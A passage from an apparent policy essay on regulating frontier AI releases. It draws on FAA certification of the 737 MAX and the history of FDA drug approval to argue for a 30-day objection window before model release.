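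The power to withhold permission isn't enough to ensure safety, as aviation shows. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX but had left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. After two crashes, it grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and did not let it fly again for 20 months. A regulator that relied on AI developers' capability estimates could make the same mistake, and would find it much harder to withdraw a model whose weights were already public.

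*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that current AI evaluation wrongly lets companies carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous, when they should have to show that it is safe. The criticism fits the FRONTIER Act, under which the government would have to justify any emergency order. But if no test can prove a model safe, requiring literal proof of safety would block every release. The FDA asks whether the evidence shows that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, not for proof that the drug is harmless. This is close to the bill's standard for an IVO.

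Copying drug approval in full would be hard because the FDA aims to review a standard application in about ten months, five times as long as the gap between the releases of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

Under a 1938 U.S. law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected. In 1962 Congress replaced this with a stricter rule requiring the agency's approval. Applying the 1938 approach to the most capable AI models, with a 30-day limit, would give an assessor's finding some force before release without letting a slow regulator hold up a model indefinitely. The regulator would have to decide in that time whether a finding was bad enough to object to, often with little evidence beyond a disputed capability estimate.
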